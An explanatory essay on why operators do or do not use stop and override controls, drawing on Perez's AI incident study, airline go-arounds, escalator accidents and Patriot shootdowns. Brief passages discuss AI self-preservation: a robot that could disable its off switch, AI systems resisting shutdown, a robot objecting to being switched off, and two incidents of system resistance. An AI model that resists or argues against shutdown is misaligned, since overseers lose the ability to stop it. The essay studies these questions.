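# Whether operators use shutdown and override controls when they have reasons not to

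## What a stop needs before anyone uses it

Shutdown and override controls let people halt an automated system or replace one of its decisions with their own. Familiar examples are mechanical, such as the red button on a lathe or the emergency brake on a train. In software, an engineer can revoke the passwords and keys that a program uses, or cut off access to an AI model. Some weapons accept an abort command in flight. Legislators have begun to ask for such controls explicitly. Oren Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but leaves open who may order the interruption and on what evidence.

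An emergency stop protects people only if somebody notices the hazard and acts, whereas a guard around a saw blade protects even a worker who is not paying attention. The person who could use the stop may have reasons not to, since stopping can cost money, look like an admission of failure, or leave an enemy or a competitor free to carry on. An engineer can test whether the button works, but whether anyone will press it depends on the people and organisations around it.

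### Terms

A *stop* is any act that halts a running system or one of its actions, from cutting the power to aborting a single attack. An *override* is a human decision that replaces or cancels the automated system's decision, though the system may keep running. For example, a driver who turns the wheel against a lane-keeping system overrides it, but the system stays on. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the system and can normally stop it. Sometimes these roles are split, as when a company runs a plant and a shift worker stands next to the stop button.

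A *discretionary stop* happens only if a person decides on it, while an *automatic stop* happens when a measured condition crosses a preset limit. Chemical plants rely on automatic stops. Sensors measure pressure or temperature, and if a reading passes its limit, valves close and the plant moves to a safe state. A loss of power commonly has the same effect. People still make decisions about an automatic stop when they set the limit, and later if they raise it or disconnect the device.

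The *trigger* is the evidence or measured condition that is supposed to lead to a stop. *Stopping authority* is the recognised right to order or carry out a stop, even against the wishes of superiors or owners. A *restart condition* is what somebody must show before the system may run again.

Writers on automation also distinguish systems by the human's role. A human is *in* the loop when the system waits for a person's approval before it acts, *on* the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, and *out of* the loop when nobody can intervene in time. Usage varies. Perez quotes the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who count a human as "in" the loop whenever she can intervene in an individual decision, which includes much of what others call "on" the loop.

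With a human in the loop, the machine acts only if the person approves, whereas with a human on the loop, it acts unless the person steps in. In the second case, any loss or embarrassment that stopping would bring makes the machine's action more likely to go ahead. Approval can also become a habit when people accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

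### Perez's four questions, and a fifth

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that the phrase "kill switch" misdescribes the problem because stopping is a practice that needs rules and institutions as well as hardware. He breaks the practice down into four questions.

Perez calls the question of what can be stopped one of technical affordances, and it includes what the stop itself might break. An escalator halts at once, usually without harm. An abrupt halt at a chemical plant may release the heat, pressure and reacting material it holds in check, so trained staff have to shut it down in a set order. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks through software tools, with little human involvement) may run across several companies' models and servers. Halting it at one point can leave the rest running, along with tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it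 has already sent.

Perez uses the term "interruption authority" for the question of who may stop a system. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, while US rules reserve the emergency shutdown of a process plant for "qualified operators". Authority can also be missing by accident. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent controlling a connected oven lets it overheat, and the only person in the kitchen is a child who has no account on the system.

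Operators need evidence that a stop is justified. Perez calls such evidence an epistemic trigger. On an escalator, a trapped rider is easy to see. In a plant, technical standards and operating licences set the readings at which a shutdown must begin. The hard case is an AI assistant that drifts from its task by small, individually reasonable steps, because no single step would justify a stop.

On a railway, a passenger may be the first to see a danger and can raise the alarm, but the driver and the controllers, who know where the other trains are, have to confirm it and act on it. Both kinds of knowledge count, or have what Perez calls epistemic standing. He argues that the developer, deployer and user of an AI agent each have part of the relevant knowledge, and that the law provides no way to combine it.

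A stop may go unused even when all four questions have good answers. Perez describes how Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston early on February 27, 2026, and was caught in the steps with his shirt tightening around his throat. The stop button was marked and beside the people who passed him, and any of them had the right to press it. Nobody did for more than twenty minutes, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. McCluskey died ten days later.

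At least some of the riders in February wanted to help, since two of them pulled at the trapped man before moving on. The transit authority afterwards ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody used the stop within about two minutes. Two incidents are weak evidence, but they fit the simpler explanation that the riders in February did not think of the button. *Non-use* means that a stop was available and warranted but nobody used it, for whatever reason. *Unwillingness* is the narrower case in which the person who could have used the stop knew of the danger and chose to continue.

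Perez comes closer to unwillingness in another scenario, where a pilot continues an unstable landing approach although the rules require him to climb away and try again. He also remarks that the party that profits from continued operation may lack an incentive to interrupt it. Willingness is not one of his four dimensions, but these cases call for a fifth question about whether the holder of the stop wants to use it. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, include a similar condition in their definition of effective oversight. On their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has the power to affect it, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over her own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. Someone who meets the first three conditions but will not make the effort is therefore not an effective overseer.

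When nobody stopped a system, it may have been because nobody could, nobody knew they should, nobody had the authority, or somebody with the ability, knowledge and authority chose not to. We need to sort cases by these four explanations before we can learn anything about willingness from a count of missing stops, such as the one Perez made from a database of AI incidents.

### Why a controller who sees the danger may not act

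*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI an established hazard analysis method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. In this method, a controller sends commands to a process and receives information back from it. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it when it is needed, gives it unnecessarily, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it in force for the wrong length of time. With a stop command, an operator might fail to stop the system, stop it needlessly, stop it too late, or end the stop too soon.

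One cause of a missing command, according to Barrett and colleagues, is a human controller who recognises that the command is necessary but will not give it. The reason may be economic, because the organisation earns its revenue from the system or depends on it to keep up with competitors. It may be operational, because a hospital or a power grid relies on the system and would suffer without it. It may be political, because powerful people have invested in the technology and resist anything that would limit their returns. Or it may be psychological, because people who have staked money and reputation on a project find it hard to admit a problem that would require shutting it down.

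Some of these reasons are more blameworthy than others. When the reason is operational, some of the damage from stopping falls on third parties, and continuing may be the right choice. The psychological reason makes it hard to tell unwillingness from ignorance, since a manager who is reluctant to shut a system down may also be slow to believe the evidence against it. Barrett and colleagues offer the list as prompts for engineers examining a particular system. They did not measure how often any of these reasons prevails.

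*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes in more detail how withdrawing an AI model can harm a company that sells access to it. Withdrawal can break products that customers have built on the model, which damages the company's reputation. The company loses income during the outage and may lose the customers for good. It may also face legal claims if its contracts do not reserve the right to withdraw the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists such economic and reputational harm separately from the overseer's own willingness to act, which it ties to tolerance for risk and a sense of responsibility. This distinction is useful because appointing a bolder overseer would not reduce the harm to the company, while reducing that harm may be enough to get an overseer of ordinary courage to act.

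### A model of the decision

Suppose that a system has a 0.2 probability of causing a harm of 100 if it keeps running, and that its operator loses 5 by stopping it. The units are arbitrary, and we assume for now that a stop prevents the harm entirely. The expected harm from letting the system run is 0.2 × 100 = 20. Society as a whole loses 5 by stopping the system and avoids an expected loss of 20, so stopping is right.

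The operator's calculation is different. Suppose the operator bears only 10% of the harm, because most of the victims are outsiders who will never recover their losses from it. Its own expected loss is 2 if it continues, but it loses the full 5 if it stops, so it continues. The operator need not be malicious or ignorant to do this, since it may agree with everyone else about the probability and size of the harm.

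In general, if *p* is the probability, *H* the harm, *s* the operator's share of the harm and *C* the cost of stopping, the operator stops when *s* × *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. Its share must therefore exceed *C* / (*p* × *H*), which is 5 / 20, or 25%, with the figures above.

*Strategic pressure* is what an operator expects to lose to a rival or enemy by stopping when the other side does not. If stopping gives the rival an advantage worth 10 and the operator counts this as its own loss, its total loss from stopping rises to 15, and its share of the harm must exceed 15 / 20, or 75%. A credible agreement that both sides stop removes the 10 and brings the threshold back to 25%.

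| Who decides, and in what situation | Expected harm to the decider | Cost of stopping | Share of harm needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 20 | 5 | – | Stop |
| Operator with a 10% share, no rival | 2 | 5 | 25% | Continue |
| Operator with a 10% share, rival carries on | 2 | 15 | 75% | Continue |
| Operator with a 10% share, both agree to stop | 2 | 5 | 25% | Continue |

In the last row, an agreement removes the strategic pressure but does not make an operator with a 10% share want to stop. The agreement would also need a penalty for breaking it, and in this example any penalty above 3 would be enough. Legal liability would instead raise the operator's share. A law that made the operator pay for 30% of the harm would be enough to make it stop if it had no rival, but not if it had one.

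The rival's advantage may be a real loss, in which case an operator who gives it weight is not being selfish. This argument is weak for two firms selling similar products, because what one loses the other largely gains. It is stronger in a war, where a government may even give up a stop deliberately so that its threats carry more weight. In the example, stopping is worthwhile even if the rival's advantage counts as a real loss, because the loss of 15 from stopping is still below the expected loss of 20 that it avoids. This assumes that a stop prevents the harm. If the rival's system would cause half of the harm anyway, stopping avoids an expected loss of only 10, so it would not be worthwhile even for an operator that bore all of the harm.

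Game theorists have built the same pressure into models of AI development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game that Domingos and Han devised, in which two companies choose in every round between safe and unsafe development. A safe company earns 1.0 if its rival is also safe and 0.6 if not. An unsafe company earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one. The unsafe choice therefore earns 1.4 more whatever the other company does, and it also moves the company faster towards the finish (1.5 steps a round against 1.0). However, it builds up a risk of later losses for the company itself. A rival's promise to be safe does not by itself reduce the 1.4 advantage, which is one reason why the agreement in our example has to be credible. The designers of the game chose these payoffs, so the game illustrates strategic pressure but does not measure it. Competition also does not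 always work against safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome.

Smaller measures also change the operator's calculation. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that AI companies prepare a range of restrictions short of full shutdown, such as blocking certain users, limiting how many outputs a model can produce in an hour, or switching off particular features. Suppose one of these costs 1 and prevents three quarters of the harm. The operator with a 10% share saves 1.5, more than the restriction costs, so it has reason to use it even though it would refuse a complete stop at a cost of 5. Everyone still bears the remaining quarter of the risk.

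### False alarms

In the model so far, the operator knows the probability of harm. In practice it has to estimate this from alarms, and its trust in them depends on how often past alarms were right. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a monitoring system that goes off too readily causes "alert fatigue", where staff come to treat each new warning as another false alarm. They base this on experience in computer security and do not measure it, but the model shows how the effect could arise even among attentive people who reason well.

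An operator that bears 40% of the harm expects to lose 8 by continuing when an alarm has a 20% chance of being real. That is more than the 5 it loses by stopping, so it stops, and it will keep doing so while it puts the chance above 12.5%. Suppose it estimates the chance from its record, in which one alarm in five has been real, and it then makes a run of needless stops. After the first, the record is one in six, and the expected loss from ignoring the next alarm falls to 6.7. That loss is 5.7 after two needless stops, exactly 5 after three, and 4.4 after four, at which point the operator ignores the next alarm.

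The alarm may be no worse than before. If each warning still has a 20% chance of being real, the chance of four false ones in a row is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41%. The needless stops were still well worth it for society, since five stops cause losses of 25 and prevent, on average, one harm of 100. The operator has had ordinary bad luck and drawn a reasonable conclusion from it.

A successful stop can also look like a needless one. If the operator halts the system and nothing happens, it may never learn whether the stop prevented an accident or was unnecessary. Barrett and colleagues describe a related error in organisations that relax their safeguards after a quiet period because they take the absence of accidents as proof that the safeguards were unnecessary. In the model, these organisations' estimate of *p* falls. At an estimate of 5%, the expected harm is only 5, so even an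 operator that bore all of it would have no reason to prefer stopping.

Fear of needless stops can also influence the design of the control. Washington's transit authority for a time avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it worried that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. According to Perez, it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a compromise for AI systems, with a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for shutdown. They also suggest logging false and missed alarms and using the log to adjust both thresholds.

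### The human in the Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best-known formal treatment of an off switch, makes much more favourable assumptions about the person who holds it. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. In the basic version the human is perfectly rational. She lets the action proceed if its utility to her is at least zero, the value the model assigns to being switched off, and otherwise she presses the switch. The robot then never does better by disabling the switch, because it learns from her choice whether the action was good for her. A later part of the paper allows for mistakes, but she makes them mostly when little is at stake. The paper's example of a worse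 overseer is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch at all. The game has one human, one decision and no rival, and the only utility in it is hers, so in the terms used above she bears all of the harm that counts. An operator with a 10% share would also decide according to its own utility, and the robot would learn nothing about the other 90% from its decision to continue. The model also assumes that the human attends to the proposal. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the Off-Switch Game as the special case in which the human always chooses to oversee.

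Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the robot's incentives. Whether AI systems resist shutdown is a separate problem from whether people try to shut them down, but Vincent Conitzer connects the two in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026). He writes that approaches that rely on an AI system accepting its off switch work well only if people can judge when to use the switch and then act on that judgment, and that people may prefer to keep enjoying the benefits. He proposes a kind of automatic stop. Developers would give the system the primary goal of being shut down and put the means of doing so behind a deliberately weak barrier, so that a system capable enough to be dangerous would break through and turn itself off.

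Even this leaves people a decision. Conitzer asks what the developers would do the morning after such a shutdown. They might study what happened and restart the system only once they understood it. Or they might strengthen the barrier and switch the system straight back on to get the work done, which would make the original safeguard pointless.

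## How often people use a stop they have

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, is the nearest thing to a general count of unused stops. The study covers many kinds of system but contains little information about why nobody stopped them. Figures on airline landings cover a single decision, and the pilots making it have a working stop, the authority to use it and a rule that requires them to.

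### Perez's incident study

The database includes an incident if somebody alleges that an AI system harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Perez used 80 of the 1,480 incidents on record in May 2026 to develop his coding rules and coded the other 1,400. He then excluded 187 in which the AI system was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents (80%). Private organisations made 76 of the 241 stops voluntarily. For example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 within a day of its first racist messages. Agencies and governments ordered 58 stops and courts 41. Platforms and cloud providers made 34 by cutting a system off. The remaining 32 came from built-in technical cutoffs, the only kill switches in the strict sense.

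The 76 private decisions are the largest group, so operators do sometimes halt their own systems, at least once a harm has become public.

Under Perez's rules, a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. In 2016 a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not record this as a stop. He does record a stop for Uber, which suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. It is hard to see how the rule separates these cases, and a looser reading would increase the number of stops counted.

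The database mostly collects failures, so the 80% is also not the rate at which people fail to stop AI systems that go wrong. Suppose operators face 10,000 dangerous malfunctions and halt 9,000 of them before anyone else notices. If the other 1,000 reach the database and somebody stops 200 of those, the database will show a stop in 20% of incidents, when the true rate is 92%. Perez acknowledges the problem and points out that the database also accepts near harms, which would include some successful stops, but nobody knows how many of its entries are of this kind.

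### How firm the coding is

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each coded every incident without access to the other's answers. Each read the database's summary of the incident and up to eight reports on it. When their answers differed, Perez decided some cases himself and applied six fixed rules to others. He settled the rest by a default that went against his own thesis that the law provides too few ways to stop AI systems.

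The models also classified each incident by whether a stop was available and used, available but not used, possible but absent, or impossible even in principle. In the final coding, no incident fell into the last category. Of the 972 incidents in which no stop was used, a stop was available in 340 (35%) and possible but absent in 632.

Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the models gave the same answer about feasibility in only 60% of incidents. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

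κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The models' answers on feasibility agreed in about 60% of incidents. Perez reports a kappa of 0.32, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 41%, so the models achieved 19 of the 59 percentage points of improvement possible over chance. On the easier question of what stopped the system, their answers agreed in 80% of incidents, with a kappa of 0.46, well below the kappa of 0.77 on a fresh sample in the last pilot.

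Perez notes that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category. This applies to the question of what stopped the system, where four in five incidents have the same answer. It does less to explain the kappa for feasibility, where the largest category holds only about half of the incidents.

The models could also agree on a wrong answer. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which they agreed, choosing hard ones, and changed the coding of five.

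The two models disagreed most about whether a stop was available but unused or absent, the distinction that matters most for judging willingness. They split this way in 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop. In a typical case, an operator could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to. Perez's default counted such a stop as available unless another rule applied, so the figure of 340 depends a good deal on that default.

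### What "available but unused" can mean

Perez's categories reflect his aim of finding gaps in the law. Of the 632 absent stops, he attributes 126 to missing technology and 506 to missing legal authority to permit or compel the use of existing means. One of the 506 concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending when they set bail and sentences. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but neither the courts that heard challenges to it nor anyone else halted its use.

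For a study of operators' willingness, many of these 506 cases belong with the 340, because the operator could have switched off its own system without waiting for a court or a regulator. Moving all of them would raise the unused stops to 846, or 87% of the incidents without a stop. That would be too many, because Perez's rules automatically treat deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through platforms as a legal gap, and often no single operator can stop the spread of such content. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Moving only the other 175 gives 515 unused stops, or 53%. The share of unused stops can be 35%, 53% or 87%, depending on what counts as having a stop.

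None of these figures measures unwillingness to use a stop. Perez calls a stop available if some actor could have activated it, by pressing a switch or using a legal power. That actor may have been a regulator with no connection to the operator. When an available stop went unused, this definition rules out inability and largely rules out a lack of authority, but the actor may not have known about the harm or may have chosen not to act.

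Operators who seem to ignore an alarm may have misunderstood it, as in an accident Perez describes at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014. Alarms warned the control room of high pressure, which the staff put down to a familiar problem with liquid collecting in the pipes. The actual cause was a toxic chemical, methyl mercaptan, and its release killed four workers.

Perez also classifies the systems by autonomy. A non-agentic system returns an output or responds to a momentary condition, an assistive one helps a person decide, and an agentic one pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision. He does not say how the 340 unused stops divide among these groups, but readers can calculate the split from his other counts.

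| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Stop possible but absent | Unused, as share of incidents without a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 538 | 26% |
| Assistive | 210 | 48 | 103 | 59 | 64% |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 35 | 57% |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 632 | 35% |

Across the whole database, incidents where no stop existed outnumber those where someone had a stop and didn't use it by almost two to one. Among assistive and agentic systems, someone had a stop in most of the incidents where none was used. Part of this difference probably comes from the rule about AI-generated content, which puts many non-agentic incidents in the "absent" column. The autonomy labels are also among the least reliable in the study, and the agentic group is small. Still, unused stops are a common problem in the systems that most resemble weapons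 and autonomous software.

Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. Perez cannot tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. He found resistance by the system itself in only two of the 1,213 incidents.

### Unstable landing approaches

Pilots call an approach stable if, by a set height above the runway, the aircraft is on the correct path at the right speed and rate of descent, with its flaps and wheels set for landing. If the approach is not stable, airline policy requires a go-around, in which the crew add power, climb away and try again. They can do this at almost any point before landing, without anyone's permission.

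The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes aviation safety, started a project in 2011 to find out why pilots so rarely follow this policy, and published the final report, Blajev and Curtis's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017). According to the Foundation's announcement, *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 96% of approaches are stable, and only about 3% of the unstable ones end in a go-around. At those rates, about 40,000 in a million approaches would be unstable, and crews would go around in about 1,200 of these and continue in the other 38,800.

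These figures avoid the main weakness of the incident database because they include approaches that ended safely. But they are rounded and getting old. Aviation Week's *Checklist*, a guide to the go-around decision, repeats the 3% figure, and Perez still relied on the 2017 report in 2026.

Ignorance of the rule or lack of authority cannot explain much of this non-use. In *Go Around Decision Making & Execution Project* (2017), a paper for a meeting of aviation safety officials from the Americas, the Foundation describes the research as a study of the psychology behind "intentional non-compliance". Of all the measured evidence, this comes closest to showing unwillingness to use a stop, but it falls short because a pilot may know that the approach breaks the criteria without believing that it is dangerous.

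A pilot may continue an unstable approach because a crash seems unlikely. Unlike the operator in the decision model, the pilot is on board and would suffer in a crash, so bearing only a small share of the harm cannot be the reason. Suppose the pilot rates the delay, fuel and awkward questions that follow a go-around as a loss of 5, and an accident as a loss of 100,000. Even counting that loss in full, the pilot will prefer to land if the chance of an accident seems lower than 1 in 20,000. Nearly all unstable approaches end in a safe landing, so each one makes the next look safer.

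The criteria are nevertheless a useful trigger. Runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or the end of the runway, are a common type of landing accident. Slides on the project that the International Civil Aviation Organization published, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, attribute 48% of them to unstable approaches and 52% to stable ones. If unstable approaches make up only 4% of the total, each is about 22 times as likely to end in an excursion as a stable one:

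(48 / 4) / (52 / 96) ≈ 22

This estimate is rough because the two sets of figures come from different data. It shows how a pilot can be right that a particular landing will almost certainly go well, while an airline with many thousands of such landings is right to forbid them.

Many accidents would still happen if crews had to go around after every unstable approach. Aviation Week reports that a Flight Safety Foundation study of 16 years of runway excursions found that going around could have prevented 83% of them. Some of these aircraft had flown a fully stable approach and became unstable only during the landing, after the point where crews usually decide whether to go around.

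A go-around can also be dangerous, as the Foundation acknowledges on its page about the *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*. The crew must switch suddenly from descending to climbing, often close to the ground and near other traffic. A pilot who continues the landing may therefore be comparing two risks, and the operational reasons for not stopping apply here as they do in hospitals and power grids.

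AIN's *The Case for Go-arounds* (2017), an article in the aviation press, reports that the researchers faulted management's oversight of go-arounds as well as pilots' decisions. They recommended an additional decision point during the approach. The slides call for a policy that crews believe in and managers actively enforce, and for better awareness of it among both groups. The slides also propose that crews regularly include accident statistics in their briefings before landing, such as the fact that approach and landing account for about 65% of accidents.

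The statistics address the pilot's low estimate of the risk. Better enforcement adds a penalty for continuing, even when the landing goes well. If the airline reviews every unstable landing and the pilot in the example expects a penalty worth more than 5, the pilot will go around however safe the landing seems.

Perez describes another response, automated warnings that pilots find difficult to ignore. Such a warning removes doubt about whether the approach is unstable, but the pilot still decides whether to continue. It would have little effect on a crew that already knows the approach breaks the rules but expects to land safely.

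### Experiments with robots and AI advice

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues controlled whether volunteers had a reason to distrust a robot. The robot led the volunteers through a building to a room, navigating badly for half of them. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the robot pointed the way out. All of the volunteers followed it, even those who had seen it navigate badly, although they could have left through the door they had come in by. In further trials the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not take the way out that they knew.

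The volunteers would have lost nothing by overriding the robot, so the result is better evidence of automation bias than of unwillingness to override. They took the robot's direction as a sign of which way was safe. Investigators of the Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 also raised the possibility that crews trusted their system too much.

Aike Horstmann and colleagues studied reluctance more directly in *Do a Robot's Social Skills and Its Objection Discourage Interaction Partners from Switching the Robot Off?* (2018). Participants completed tasks with a small humanoid robot and could then choose whether to switch it off. When the robot objected and asked to stay on, participants were more likely to leave it running than when it stayed silent, though most still switched it off. Leaving the robot on endangered nobody, so there was no need to stop it, but the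 experiment shows that a machine's objection can make people less likely to use an optional stop even when they know how.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked members of the public in several countries to identify aircraft, as a soldier might. Respondents could revise their answers after receiving advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was greatest among people with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those who knew more. If this pattern also holds for soldiers, a short introduction to an AI system could make its operators less likely to override it.

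Participants in these experiments had no revenue to lose by stopping the machine, no superior to disappoint and no enemy who would benefit if they hesitated. The experiments therefore show how people judge a machine when they are free to disagree with it, but not how many would accept a serious loss to stop one.

### Two accidents on one escalator

Riders at Davis station also had little to lose by stopping the escalator that trapped Steven McCluskey in February 2026. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about 12 people walked past him. After roughly 18 minutes, one passer-by called the emergency number, which brought staff from the transit authority, the MBTA, but the caller did not use the stop button either.

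In the second accident, on July 31, a woman fell on the same escalator and her clothing caught in the machinery. According to the Boston television station WHDH (2026), the person just ahead of her pressed the stop. The woman was left with a hand injury. The MBTA praised the rider who pressed the stop (Elevator World, 2026).

The circumstances of the two incidents differed, so the campaign that the MBTA ran after McCluskey's death may not deserve the credit. McCluskey fell shortly before five in the morning, and people passed him on a staircase beside the escalator. In July, another rider was directly in front of the woman, on the moving steps and close to the button at the bottom.

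People in Boston had also used these buttons before the campaign. In September 2021 an escalator at Back Bay station ran backwards and injured nine people. One rider told NECN, a regional news channel, that she knew there was a stop button, looked for it and held it down until the steps stopped. Someone had done the same during a malfunction there in 2011, according to NBC10 Boston. In both cases the danger was obvious and affected a whole crowd, whereas a man lying still at the foot of an escalator before dawn is easier to misread.

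The July accident is only weak evidence about whether the campaign worked. Suppose that without a campaign somebody would press the button promptly in half of such accidents, and that a successful campaign would raise this to 90%. A prompt stop is then 1.8 times as likely if the campaign worked as if it did not. Someone who initially gave the campaign a 50% chance of working should now raise that to about 64%. To be confident, we would need to see several more prompt stops, and we would also need to hear about the accidents in which nobody pressed the button.

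The February accident also doesn't establish that bystanders are usually indifferent. Perez cites research by Richard Philpot and colleagues in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts caught on video. But pulling two people apart is a more familiar response than finding a switch.

Staff whose job includes responding to accidents may be quicker. On May 15, 2026, a person with a pushcart fell backwards on an escalator at Rhode Island Avenue station in Washington. The rail system's safety regulator found from the video that the station manager shut the escalators down about 57 seconds later and went up to help (WMSC, *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection*, 2026). One case cannot establish a typical response time, but the manager was on duty nearby and responsible for the station, while at Davis the first employee arrived only after a passer-by had called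 for help.

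## Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003

Air defence crews face a pressure that the laboratory experiments lacked, because an enemy missile may get through if they hesitate. During the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews operating Patriot batteries twice shot down aircraft from their own side, although both times somebody had a way to hold fire. On 23 March they destroyed a British Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator. On 2 April they destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

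### Patriot's two firing modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station where the crew sits. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The radar detects objects, and the system's computer tracks them and classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the system then goes from classification to launch. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement (human on the loop). An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

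Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and misidentification is much more likely. The Army's original guidance therefore told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to engage Iraqi Scud missiles too quickly for a person to direct each step. Hawley writes that the Army came out of that war overconfident and began to rely on automatic mode without thinking enough about its limits.

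### The Tornado

The most detailed public account of the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the air force's inquiry. At 2.48 am local time, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight towards the battery.

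The battery sent an electronic IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but it received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and it fired. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

The computer misclassified the Tornado partly because the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover those from all over the world. A descending Tornado that did not answer the IFF challenge met these criteria. The inquiry concluded that they should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

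The challenge used Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, a fault that might not trigger any warning in the cockpit. The airmen could follow the procedures for flying without IFF only if they knew it had failed. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would not have helped if the power failure had stopped the transponder from replying at all.

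The crew also knew little about what else was in the sky. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had more information about nearby aircraft.

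The crew could have held fire just by waiting. The computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If the target had been a real missile, it could have destroyed their radar and killed them while they waited. American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the military news report *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

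The battery's operating mode is less clear. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person approved the shot, while Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Either way, the crew had time to prevent the launch but saw no reason to.

### The standby order and the F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any missile was fired. By default, a battery could then not fire, even in automatic mode, until someone returned a launcher to ready status. But in automatic mode, an order to make a launcher ready could now cause it to fire.

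On 2 April, Patriot batteries were defending an Army division near Karbala, south-west of Baghdad. Two of them reported an incoming ballistic missile to the battalion's command centre. The tactical director there, the officer in charge of engagements, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

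According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference had created a false track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The interceptor used its own seeker for the last part of its flight and, with no missile there, homed in on White's F/A-18. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, instead said in a summary quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* that the two batteries had mistaken the jet itself for a missile. The difference matters for prevention because, if Hawley is right, a perfect transponder on the F/A-18 would not have removed the false track that led to the launch.

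CENTCOM also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for putting launchers into launch status, but did not explain how. White radioed that he had seen two missiles launch. They hit his aircraft less than ten seconds later, according to his father, who heard this from Navy officials.

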